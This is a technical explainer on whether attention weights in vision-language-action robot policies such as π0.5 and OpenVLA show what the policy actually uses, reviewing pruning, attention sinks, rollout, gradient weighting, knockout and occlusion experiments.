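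The selected patches can also contain information from the deleted ones, because all the patches pass through the first two layers before any are deleted. When Liu and colleagues deleted 75% of the patches one layer earlier, OpenVLA's average success fell from 74.5% to 58.5%, probably because the deleted patches could no longer contribute information in the second layer. A kept patch showing the mug may therefore contain information about the table around it.

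Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *When and What to Prune?* that attention from action tokens is spread over many patches in the early layers and concentrates on fewer in the middle layers. Their method, SAPrune, deletes patches in three stages, at points where the attention has settled. With SAPrune, OpenVLA succeeds 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the full model in the same tests, and π0.5 succeeds 95.9% of the time, compared with 96.6%.

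SAPrune's headline figure is also 87.5% of patches deleted, but this applies only to the last 5 of OpenVLA's 32 layers, which process 32 of the 256 patches. Of the other layers, 3 process all 256, 14 process 128, and 10 process 64. The average is about 105 patches per layer, so SAPrune deletes roughly 59% overall. When Shi and colleagues instead cut straight to 32 patches near the start, success fell to 55.1%.

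Deleting patches later wasn't always safer, however. A schedule that made all three cuts a few layers later than SAPrune's succeeded only 67.4% of the time, even though it kept more patches for longer. If losing information too early were the only problem, this schedule should have done at least as well as SAPrune's. The ranking of patches may be less reliable at the layers where it made its cuts.

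At each stage, SAPrune reserves some places for the patches that get the most attention from the action tokens. The rest go to patches that respond differently to the action and the words of the instruction, so that the selection covers more of the context. Average success fell from 74.0% to 67.0% without this second group, and to 63.9% without the places reserved for the most-attended patches. So the patches with the highest action attention matter, but they don't include everything the robot needs.

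Policies can succeed in LIBERO largely from memory, so these results may not fully apply elsewhere. A few patches that identify the scene might be enough, even if they showed poorly where the objects were. Liu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA in SIMPLER, a simulator built to resemble a real robot's surroundings. Deleting 75% of patches with their method lowered success from 52.1% to 50.4%, while FastV lowered it to 38.1%. Shi and colleagues tested π0.5 on about 10,000 LIBERO tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, object layout and other conditions. Success was 84.5% with SAPrune and 85.7% without.

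Showing that the selected patches are sufficient does not show that the policy depends on them. A robot that succeeds with 32 particular patches might also succeed with a different 32, and the full policy may normally use information from patches it can do without. Testing dependence would require deleting the selected patches and keeping the others. Shi and colleagues caution that attention may not reflect a patch's causal contribution, particularly when the attention is spread out or falls on the background.

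### Do the actions in a chunk use different evidence?

Each of the 50 actions in a π0.5 chunk has its own queries, so in principle an early action could attend to the mug the gripper is about to grasp, and a late one to the plate where the mug has to go.

Wang and colleagues, in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, found no such division. Attention to the image and the instruction was nearly identical across actions. This held throughout the task and at different denoising steps. The same pattern appeared in GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA robot policy with a different design.

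This weakens the idea that each action selects its own evidence. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so if the weights in a given head really are identical for actions 1 and 40, both actions get the same information from the image there. Any difference between the two movements has to come from their own vectors, which start from different noise and positions in the chunk, or from attention among the actions. A heatmap labelled as the evidence for action 40 would be equally accurate for action 1.

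Sharing evidence across actions can be reasonable. A chunk may last only a second, and the arm may spend all of it approaching the same mug. All 50 actions also come from a single set of images, so none of them can respond to changes along the way. But the first actions alter the scene, so later ones depend on predictions about it, and Wang and colleagues argue that the old image becomes increasingly misleading for those later actions.

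Xu, Shan and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) looked at π0.5's layers separately and found less uniformity. In roughly layers 9 to 15 of 18, the first actions attended mainly to a few language tokens. Later actions attended more to the image, but spread their weight over nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues plotted averages, which could hide a pattern limited to certain layers. The two groups also trained their copies of π0.5 on different tasks. Later actions did not pick out a different object in either study.

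Much of the attention weight on language fell on the first language token, which may be acting as an attention sink. To test what the action tokens get from language, Wang and colleagues set all the attention weights on language to zero. In a version of π0.5 that predicts 10 actions at a time, success barely changed. They call the effect generally small and suggest that the image tokens already contain most of the information in the instruction.

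In the 50-action version, the effect was larger than that description suggests. Success fell from 92.7% to 81.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 91.2% to 79.6% on LIBERO-10, but by only 2 to 3 points on the other two suites. (The masking comparison appears to list the unmasked scores under the wrong suites, so the unmasked scores here come from the paper's main results for the same setting.) LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene the same and changes the goal, so a policy that has lost part of its instruction should do worse there.

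### What actions get from each other

Within a chunk, attention concentrates on the first and last actions. Wang and colleagues found that attention to these two stays high for nearby actions, then drops quickly with distance. They call the two actions "radial action sinks" and suggest that they serve as anchors, because the first action is the easiest to predict and both help one chunk join smoothly to the next. They proposed this explanation after seeing the pattern and didn't test it by altering either token to see how the other actions changed.

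How much a policy attends to the scene versus the other actions can also change during a task. *Rewiring Semantics, Dynamics, and Control* (2026) describes a policy whose action tokens can attend to features from a vision-language model, features from a world model (a network that predicts how the scene will change), and the other actions in the chunk. In 300 runs of six simulated kitchen tasks, attention to the other actions rose as the gripper neared its target and first touched it, while attention to the world model fell. The reverse happened around the time of a successful grasp, or when an object or door began to move.

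One interpretation offered there is that the final approach calls for small adjustments to a movement already under way. The shifts are averages with confidence intervals, which are better evidence than a few selected pictures. But they describe the chunk as a whole, so they don't show whether individual actions use different parts of the scene.

### Using the weights to decide when to look again

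A robot rarely executes a whole chunk before taking new images and predicting again. Stopping early keeps the robot responsive, but switching chunks too often can make it hesitate. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded 70.6% of the time on average when it executed all 50 actions, and 94.9% when it executed the best fixed number for each suite, which ranged from 5 to 15.

Wang and colleagues' method, AutoHorizon, picks a new number for every chunk from the weights that actions give each other. They interpret strong attention to the anchors as a sign that the policy is still confident in its predictions. The method first averages the weights over layers and heads, and drops the 10% of actions whose attention is most spread out. For each action i, it then computes the average position that the action attends to,

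μᵢ = Σ j · Sᵢⱼ

where Sᵢⱼ is the weight action i gives to action j. It never lets μ decrease from one action to the next. While μ keeps rising, the actions are attending further and further along the chunk. AutoHorizon looks for the first action at which μ rises by less than 0.3.

Suppose μ is 2.0, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.2 for four successive actions. The increases are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2, so the search ends at 4.2. AutoHorizon rounds this down to 4 and adds 1, so the robot executes five actions. AutoHorizon also runs the same search backwards from the end of the chunk. If the two searches together cover the whole chunk, the robot executes all of it.

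On LIBERO, AutoHorizon averaged 95.3%, only 0.3 points above the best fixed settings. It is mostly more convenient, because finding those settings took many trial runs and AutoHorizon needs none. On three tasks with a real arm, it scored 98%, 92% and 99% on a scale that gives credit for partly completed tasks, compared with 97%, 81.5% and 97.5% for the best fixed settings. Each score comes from ten trials, and the one large gap is on a task where results varied a lot between trials.

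Tests by other groups were less favourable. Xu and colleagues ran AutoHorizon with π0.5 on ten tasks from RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. It succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always executing 10 actions. But on their real robot, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed number of actions.

Xu and colleagues propose a different signal, the spread of each action's attention over the image and instruction. They measure it by entropy,

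E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of that attention going to token i. Entropy is 0 if one token gets everything and about 6.9 if all 968 visual and language tokens get equal shares. The robot stops once entropy levels off near its maximum.

They checked this signal against demonstrations that the policy hadn't trained on. The quarter of predictions with the highest entropy had an average squared error 10.4 times that of the rest. The correlation between entropy and error was weak, at 0.19, or 0.21 after accounting for an action's position in the chunk. Very diffuse attention is therefore a sign of likely error, but smaller differences in entropy predict error poorly. The resulting method succeeded in 62.9% of RoboTwin runs. With 3,000 runs per method, its lead over the fixed 10 actions could be due to chance.

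The largest comparison doesn't favour attention as a signal for when to stop. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoHorizon on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, where it succeeded 59.0% of the time, against 57.8% for the best of three fixed numbers of actions. The paper's own method uses only the speed of the predicted movement, not attention. It stops when the arm has slowed down sharply and is about to speed up again, which often coincides with a grasp or release. This raised success to 64.2%, or to 62.4% with a single slowdown threshold for all tasks. Since the predicted actions alone often reveal a good stopping point, AutoHorizon's gains are weak evidence that attention between actions measures the policy's confidence.

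## Why can a large attention weight fail to show what the policy used?

Attention multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, but an attention map shows only the weights. Suppose a patch of bare table has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a patch showing a mug has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The table then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the mug one of length 0.5. The mug contributes more than five times as much as the table, even though the table is nine times as bright on the map.

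*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this matters in BERT, a language model. For each token, it computed ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the weight and f(x) is the value vector transformed by the head's output matrix. BERT's separator token, which only marks where a passage ends, gets very large weights but contributes little. Its weights and the lengths of f(x) have a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel out. For ordinary words the correlation is only −0.06, and across all tokens the length of f(x) is typically within about 22% of its average. The weights are therefore a rough guide to what most tokens in BERT contribute, but they are badly misleading for a few.

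### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives large attention weights but carries little useful information. Softmax encourages sinks because a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful, and weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, looked for sinks in a version of π0.5 trained on simulated household tasks. The best match was the start token, a fixed marker at the beginning of the input. These are their figures for the second of the model's 18 layers, with the product of weight and value length added as a rough estimate of each group's contribution:

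| Tokens | Share of attention | Value length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.780 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| All image tokens | 0.012 | 12.50 (median) | 0.15 |
| All language tokens | 0.112 | 6.19 (median) | 0.69 |

The start token gets 65 times as much attention as all the image tokens together, but its product is only about four times as large as theirs. The language tokens have a larger product than either.

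A small value can still affect the actions. When Zheng and colleagues set the start token's value to zero and kept the weights, success rose from 107 to 140 of 250 episodes. In a second run the gain was smaller, at 6 percentage points. But replacing the value with one recorded in a different scene left success at 107. The start token adds nearly the same vector whatever the cameras show, so the policy depends on it without learning anything about the scene from it. Why the policy does better without this vector is unclear. (The first and last actions in a chunk, which earlier work called sinks, have values of ordinary length and get their extra weight from the encoding of position.)

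Attention sinks also occur in images. *VLA Knows Its Limits* cites research reporting that large weights in vision-language models often fall on eye-catching but irrelevant patches. Vision transformers can also use the tokens of uninformative patches, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image. Adding register tokens (learned tokens that belong to no patch) gives the network somewhere else to store it. Without registers, an attention map may highlight a blank wall. The policy may be using that patch's token, but for the stored information rather than for anything on the wall.

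Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found an extreme case while debugging a policy built on π0.5. The action tokens attended to the same few patches in all three cameras and in every frame. Twelve patch positions received 31.9% of the attention on the images, when an even spread would have given them less than 5%. The cause was in the pretrained vision encoder, which adds a position vector to every patch. A few of these vectors were far longer than average, including one with a length of 313 when the average was 22.

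Larchenko and colleagues added registers and other places for spare attention, but at first the registers barely changed and the same patches stayed bright. Partway through training, the team copied the position vectors of the brightest patches into the registers and replaced the originals with averages of their neighbours. The attention maps then followed the objects and the grippers, which made them far more readable. The training loss recovered within a few hundred steps, but there is no evidence that the robot succeeded more often.

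Other π0.5 maps may have the same flaw, because the oversized vectors came with the pretrained encoder. This could help explain why π0.5's most-attended patch was away from the robot and the relevant objects in more than a third of the steps Shi and colleagues measured on LIBERO-10.

### Mixing and bypasses

A patch token represents a single square of the image only before the first attention layer. Each layer adds information from other tokens, so a bright patch on a late layer's attention map may depend little on the pixels underneath it.

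Suppose that in one layer the table token puts 0.8 of its attention on the mug token and 0.2 on itself, while the mug token attends only to itself. In the next layer, an action token puts 0.9 of its attention on the table and 0.1 on the mug. If all values have the same length, the share of the information that originally came from the mug is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

The map puts 90% of the weight on the table, but 82% of the information came from the mug.

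Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each token's old vector to the output of the attention step. If half of the table token's new vector is its old one, the mug's share drops to 46%. If nine tenths is old, the share is 17%. The attention map is the same in all three cases. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites evidence that residual connections and normalisation cancel much of the mixing between tokens in language models, so the raw weights can also exaggerate how far information has spread.

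Other information reaches the action without passing through the attention shown on the map. Larchenko and colleagues gave their action expert two extra tokens that supply the task and its current stage directly, whereas the expert in the original π0.5 receives the task only through the vision-language model. Joint angles don't come from image patches either. When they are enough to predict the next movement, the action may hardly depend on the cameras, but a map scaled to cover only the image patches will still have bright spots.

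### Averages over heads and layers

Averaging across heads can almost hide a specialised head, as in the earlier example where one head's 80% on a mug became 14% in the average of eight. It can also create a peak that isn't the main target of any head. Suppose each of eight heads puts 60% of its attention on a different useful patch and 15% on the same sink, with the rest spread thinly. The sink is then the brightest spot on the averaged map, at 15%, while each useful patch has only a little over 7.5%.

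A plain average also counts all heads equally, so a head whose output is close to zero affects the map as much as one that largely determines the next movement. Averaging over layers can also mislead, because a patch token may contain mostly information about its own pixels in an early layer and a summary of the scene in a late one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing argued about these problems before transformers were common in robot policies. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention in models that classify text or answer questions. Most of its results come from a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it.

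They first compared the weights with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3. The correlation with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, was 0.37. Replacing the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to about 0.65, as we'd expect if mixing information between words were a large part of the problem.

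They then looked for different weights that would produce the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Moving the emphasis to "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged. Jain and Wallace argued that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is therefore misleading, because an equally good one highlights a different word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained network could produce them. Many different weights can also be expected to give the same answer when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to a single number.

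Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then used each set of weights in a simple model that processes each word without context. On a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, that model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about the words. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

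They also checked whether the models needed attention. On one set of news articles, the models scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones, so that task can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's output. Their conclusion depends on what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. Attention can be a plausible explanation without being the only faithful one.

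The correlation results carry over to VLAs most directly, because VLAs mix their tokens through many layers before producing an action. The argument about alternative weights may carry over less well. An action chunk contains hundreds of numbers instead of one, so fewer sets of weights should reproduce it.

Zheng and colleagues ran a robot version of the test on the attention between actions in π0.5. They replaced the weights with a fixed profile, estimated from other tasks, that depended only on how far apart two actions were in the chunk. On three tasks, the robot succeeded in 64 of 150 episodes with the fixed profile, 58 with the original weights and only 6 with equal weights. The policy needs the general pattern, but changes in it from frame to frame apparently matter little for success on these tasks. Those changes could still track the policy's confidence, as AutoHorizon assumes, without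 much influencing the actions. The experiment left attention to the images unchanged, so it doesn't settle whether a fixed map of image attention would work as well.

There is also some evidence that large weights tend to mark things that matter. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified the image region that a vision-language model attended to when given the correct answer, then masked words in the model's responses. Masking words that had attended strongly to that region lowered the probability of the original answer more than masking other words from similar positions. This result is an average over many words, so a single large weight can still fall on an attention sink.

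### Three repairs and what they assume

Value-weighted attention puts the missing factor back. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied it to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. For action token i and source token j they compute

e_ij = Σ A_ij v_j W^O

where the sum runs over all heads and layers, v_j is the value vector and W^O is the head's output matrix. They then divide the length of e_ij by the total over all source tokens. Adding the vectors before measuring their length allows contributions in opposite directions to cancel. The method still assumes that longer contributions matter more, and that vectors from early and late layers can be added as if nothing happened to them in between. It also credits a token with everything it contains, including what it picked up from other tokens.

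The last assumption matters for instructions. On RoboTwin, instruction tokens account for only about 1.7% of the measured contribution in π0.5. But when Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success fell from 72.8% to 48.9% in the benchmark's standard setting. Part of the instruction's influence probably reaches the actions through π0.5's image tokens, where it is counted as visual. The new sentence may also have disrupted the policy because it was unfamiliar, but even then, changing tokens with a 1.7% share had a large effect.

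Attention rollout deals with mixing. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout replaces the weight matrix W of each layer with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

and multiplies the results for successive layers. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which keeps each token's old content. In the example of the mug and the table, this is the calculation that gave 46%. The other two answers, 82% and 17%, show how much depends on the choice of 0.5, for which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* finds no justification. Rollout also ignores the lengths of the values and all the processing between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats the "information flow" it traces as a property of the rollout calculation, which can differ from what happens inside the network.

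Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that weight increased slightly. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.2. This can expose a sink, because increasing the weight on an irrelevant token should change little. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that in many cases gradient-based rankings predicted the effect of a text classifier's attention weights better than the size of the weights did. But a gradient describes the effect of only a small change, so it may not predict what happens when a patch is removed. The method also needs a single number to differentiate, such as a classifier's score for the chosen class, whereas a robot policy outputs a whole sequence of movements.

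### GRAF-VLA on a robot policy

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, adapted gradient weighting to VLAs that generate actions by flow matching and tested it on Evo-1, a small model of this kind. Ordinary rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. This doesn't work for Evo-1's action decoder, where 50 action tokens attend to 1,025 tokens for the images, the instruction and the robot's state, because two 50-by-1,025 matrices can't be multiplied. The decoder also repeats its calculation over 32 denoising steps.

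GRAF-VLA scores each weight in the decoder as

Γ = max(0, G · A)

where A is the attention weight and G its gradient. It gives more influence to heads and layers with strong gradients, favours later layers, and averages over the denoising steps. A second calculation follows the attention inside the language model from layer to layer, much as rollout does. The final map puts both results on the same scale and combines them, with 90% of the weight on the language model and only 10% on the decoder. It is therefore mostly a map of which tokens matter to other tokens before the action decoder reads them, not of where the action tokens attend.

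GRAF-VLA uses the sum of the squared outputs of the action decoder as the single number. If a patch changes a predicted movement from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the robot moves in a different direction, but the sum is 25 both times. A patch that steers the arm without changing the size of the movement could therefore get a low score.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the maps by hiding the highest-ranked patches, which should make the robot fail, and by keeping only those patches, which should let it succeed. They updated the ranking every time the robot took new images. For comparison, they hid or kept random patches and patches ranked by raw attention, averaged over either the early layers or all layers. The tests used LIBERO and Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Success rates in percent:

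| Test | Random | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, 30% hidden | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, only 10% kept | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Meta-World, only 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, 10% hidden | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, 30% hidden | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
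| LIBERO, only 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only 70% kept | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

On Meta-World, GRAF-VLA is clearly the best of the four. Raw attention averaged over all layers does no better than chance when the policy sees only the selected patches, though hiding those patches hurts performance more than hiding random ones. Raw attention from the early layers does better in every row up to 30%, as we'd expect if tokens in later layers are less closely tied to their own pixels.

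GRAF-VLA does less well on LIBERO. Early-layer attention leads it by 19 percentage points when 30% of the patches are kept and by 18 when 10% are hidden, although Agrawal and colleagues describe raw attention as "slightly better" there when they change only a small share of the patches. GRAF-VLA is ahead only when the policy keeps most of the image. The comparison may also favour GRAF-VLA, because Agrawal and colleagues tuned its settings on each benchmark using the same kind of test, with different random seeds, and did not tune the raw-attention baseline.

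The comparison also depends on the test. Agrawal and colleagues also measured how far a single predicted chunk moved when they changed the patches, without letting the robot act on the result. On Meta-World, hiding 40% of the patches moved the chunk by 19.03 with raw attention and 18.05 with GRAF-VLA. Raw attention was slightly ahead on this test, although GRAF-VLA was much better at predicting failure on the same benchmark. The two tests can disagree because a large change in an action may be harmless, while a small one at the moment of grasping can ruin the attempt.

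GRAF-VLA's maps also highlight image corners that are irrelevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder uses the corner tokens to store information about the whole image, which would make those tokens important even though the corner pixels are not. They haven't tested this, and their masking method can't test it because it removes a patch's content before the encoder has stored anything there. One test would be to mask the corner patches before the encoder and, in a separate run, mask the corresponding tokens after it. If the explanation is right, only the later mask should do much harm.

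## What happens when attended content is removed or blocked?

Robot policies usually fail when their action tokens can't attend to the image, so their actions depend on the image information that attention passes on. There is less evidence that the actions depend on the particular regions an attention map highlights. The result also depends on how the content is removed, because blurring a ball, blacking out a gripper or blocking a connection inside the network creates a condition that was absent from training.

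### Blurring parts of the screen

An early test of dependence used Atari agents that have no attention mechanism. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of a frame at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. For an area centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft-edged spot that is strongest at (i, j) and almost gone 15 pixels away. The importance of that area is

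S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) stands for the scores the agent gives its possible moves, before the softmax. If blurring changes the scores of two moves from (2, 1) to (1, 3), S is ½ (1 + 4) = 2.5. Repeating this at every fifth pixel produces a perturbation map. A second map shows the effect on the agent's estimate of future reward.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, yet its saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly any of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of movements that works against this predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. The map therefore doesn't show that the agent ignores the ball.

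To test the maps on a case where they knew the answer, they also added pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the move an expert agent would probably make, and trained agents that could rely on this hint. The maps helped non-experts identify these agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of blur but measures its effect on a hidden layer instead of the output.

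### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A perturbation map shows that blurring an area matters, but researchers usually go on to say why it matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used importance maps of various kinds. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine relied on attention maps, and none of those had been tested. (The list leaves out the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest, which was a test of sorts.)

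Atrey and colleagues also object to blurring because the game could never produce a frame with one smudged patch, so the agent's reaction to it may reveal little about normal play. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can set object positions or the score. The game then draws an ordinary frame, although perhaps one the agent has rarely seen. They made perturbation maps, gradient maps and maps based on masking whole objects, but no attention maps.

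Their first case was the tunnel that Breakout agents dig through the wall of bricks. The tunnel is bright on the maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was. But this part of the study measured only the maps, so the agent may still have aimed at the moved tunnel.

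The second case was Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward under each change, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss varied between changes. The score's brightness on the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score, but they didn't show how it used the number.

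For the object maps, the change in brightness and the change in reward had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper calls all but one of these statistically insignificant, whereas its own full results show that only one is. They are weak in any case.)

The third case was the impression that Amidar's enemies become brighter as they approach the player. The object maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. The perturbation maps showed a modest negative correlation during ordinary play, between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, although the paper describes this as no correlation. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent sign. Someone watching the videos could therefore have noticed a real pattern but wrongly attributed it to distance.

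### Blocking the path from image to action

An attention knockout blocks a path inside the network without changing the image. Shi and colleagues, who scored the attention maps of π0.5 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, also ran knockouts on both models. They add a very large negative number to the attention scores they want to block, before the softmax. In the earlier example of three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first patch changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. A knockout therefore removes one source and increases the query's weights on all the others.

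The blocks apply at two stages, first when the model processes the image and text, and then when the action tokens attend to the result. The table gives success rates in percent, from 200 episodes per suite.

| Policy and blocked path | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
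| π0.5, actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, between image and text, and actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, text to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

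π0.5 almost always fails when its action tokens can't attend to the image. Its text tokens may still hold some visual information, but evidently not enough to steer the arm.

OpenVLA kept more than half of its success on LIBERO-Spatial under the same block. Its text tokens come after the image patches and can pass information from them to the action tokens. When the text tokens couldn't attend to the image either, OpenVLA never succeeded. A map of its action-to-image attention leaves out this indirect route.

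Blocking an attention path isn't harmful in itself. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the attention from π0.5's action tokens to the instruction's words, average success fell by just 1.3 points. This control is useful but limited, since the instruction has few tokens and the images have hundreds. Blocking an equal number of background patches would be a fairer comparison and would begin to show which patches matter. The experiment shows that the actions need the image, but not that they need the patches with the largest attention weights.

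Blocking π0.5's access to the image only around its most vulnerable layer had most of the effect of a wider block, reducing success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. The action tokens' attention to the image is strongest near that layer, so the layers with strong attention to the image are at least roughly the ones where the policy depends on it most. OpenVLA is vulnerable over a wider range of layers.

The effect of blocking text is harder to interpret. On LIBERO-10, preventing π0.5's action tokens from attending to any text lowered its success rate to 39.0%, but blocking just the instruction lowered it only to 86.0%. Blocking the start token and a line break, which contain no information about the task, lowered it to 57.5%.

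The start token is an attention sink, so blocking it moves its large share of attention to other tokens, which may be what disrupts the policy. Zheng and colleagues had left that share in place and set only the start token's value to zero, and success rose. They used different tasks and left the line break alone, but "removing" a token can mean interventions with opposite results.

For OpenVLA, the text block covers the whole prompt, including the fixed question around the instruction, so the 0% result doesn't show that the action tokens depend on the words that name the task.

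### Two blocks that do less harm than one

Surprisingly, the table shows that π0.5 did better on LIBERO-10 with two attention pathways blocked than with either one blocked alone. Its success rate was 0% with attention between image and text blocked, 39.0% with the actions blocked from attending to the text, and 71.5% with both blocked. Shi and colleagues report the last figure without explaining it.

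Lost information can't fully explain the two low scores, because both blocks together leave the action tokens with less information than either does alone. A more likely reason is that text tokens that never attended to an image have vectors unlike any in the policy's training, which may disrupt the action tokens that attend to them. The second block removes this bad input, so the action tokens can rely on the images.

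On LIBERO-10, the visible objects tend to indicate the task, so the images alone would often be enough. On LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one layout, so a policy can't identify the task from the images. Success there was 10.5% with the double block, about what a policy would get by performing the same task every time.

The explanation doesn't fit every suite. On LIBERO-Object, adding the second block lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%, so the action tokens were still getting something useful from the text. The explanation could be tested by giving the action tokens text vectors recorded in a normal run. If success returned, the unfamiliar vectors would explain the drop. Shi and colleagues leave this kind of restoration to future work and caution that a knockout shows only what the policy needs under that intervention.

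The same doubt applies to π0.5's score of 0–4% without action-to-image attention, because the policy was never trained under that condition either. Results from a different kind of intervention reduce this doubt somewhat.

### Hiding objects from the cameras

Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the camera images without changing the network. They hid the target object, the gripper, the whole robot or the background, and replaced it with background colour, black or a coarse mosaic. The table shows how many percentage points each policy's success rate fell, averaged over the four suites. They also tested OpenVLA-OFT, the version with continuous actions.

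| What they hid, and the fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target, black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot, black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Background, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
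| Background, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| *Success with nothing hidden* | *86.6* | *69.5* | *96.2* |

π0.5 lost most when the target disappeared, and on LIBERO-10 it then failed every time. This supports the knockout result, because it shows by another method that the policy needs visual information.

OpenVLA's success rate fell most when the robot disappeared from view, dropping practically to zero. It doesn't receive the robot's joint angles, so it can locate the arm only through the camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which does receive the robot's state, lost only 18.4 points. In this set-up, π0.5 also works from images and text alone, which may be why it depends so heavily on seeing the gripper.

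The colour used to hide an object can change how much the object appears to matter. Hiding the gripper lowered π0.5's performance by 52.9 points when the fill matched the background, but by only 6.7 points when it was black. A black shape still shows where the gripper is, so the policy seems to rely on the gripper's position much more than its appearance.

The background results are less clear. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies use the layout of the scene, but a completely black room may also disrupt them because it looks strange. The mosaic leaves the rough layout visible and looks less strange, so its smaller effect fits both explanations.

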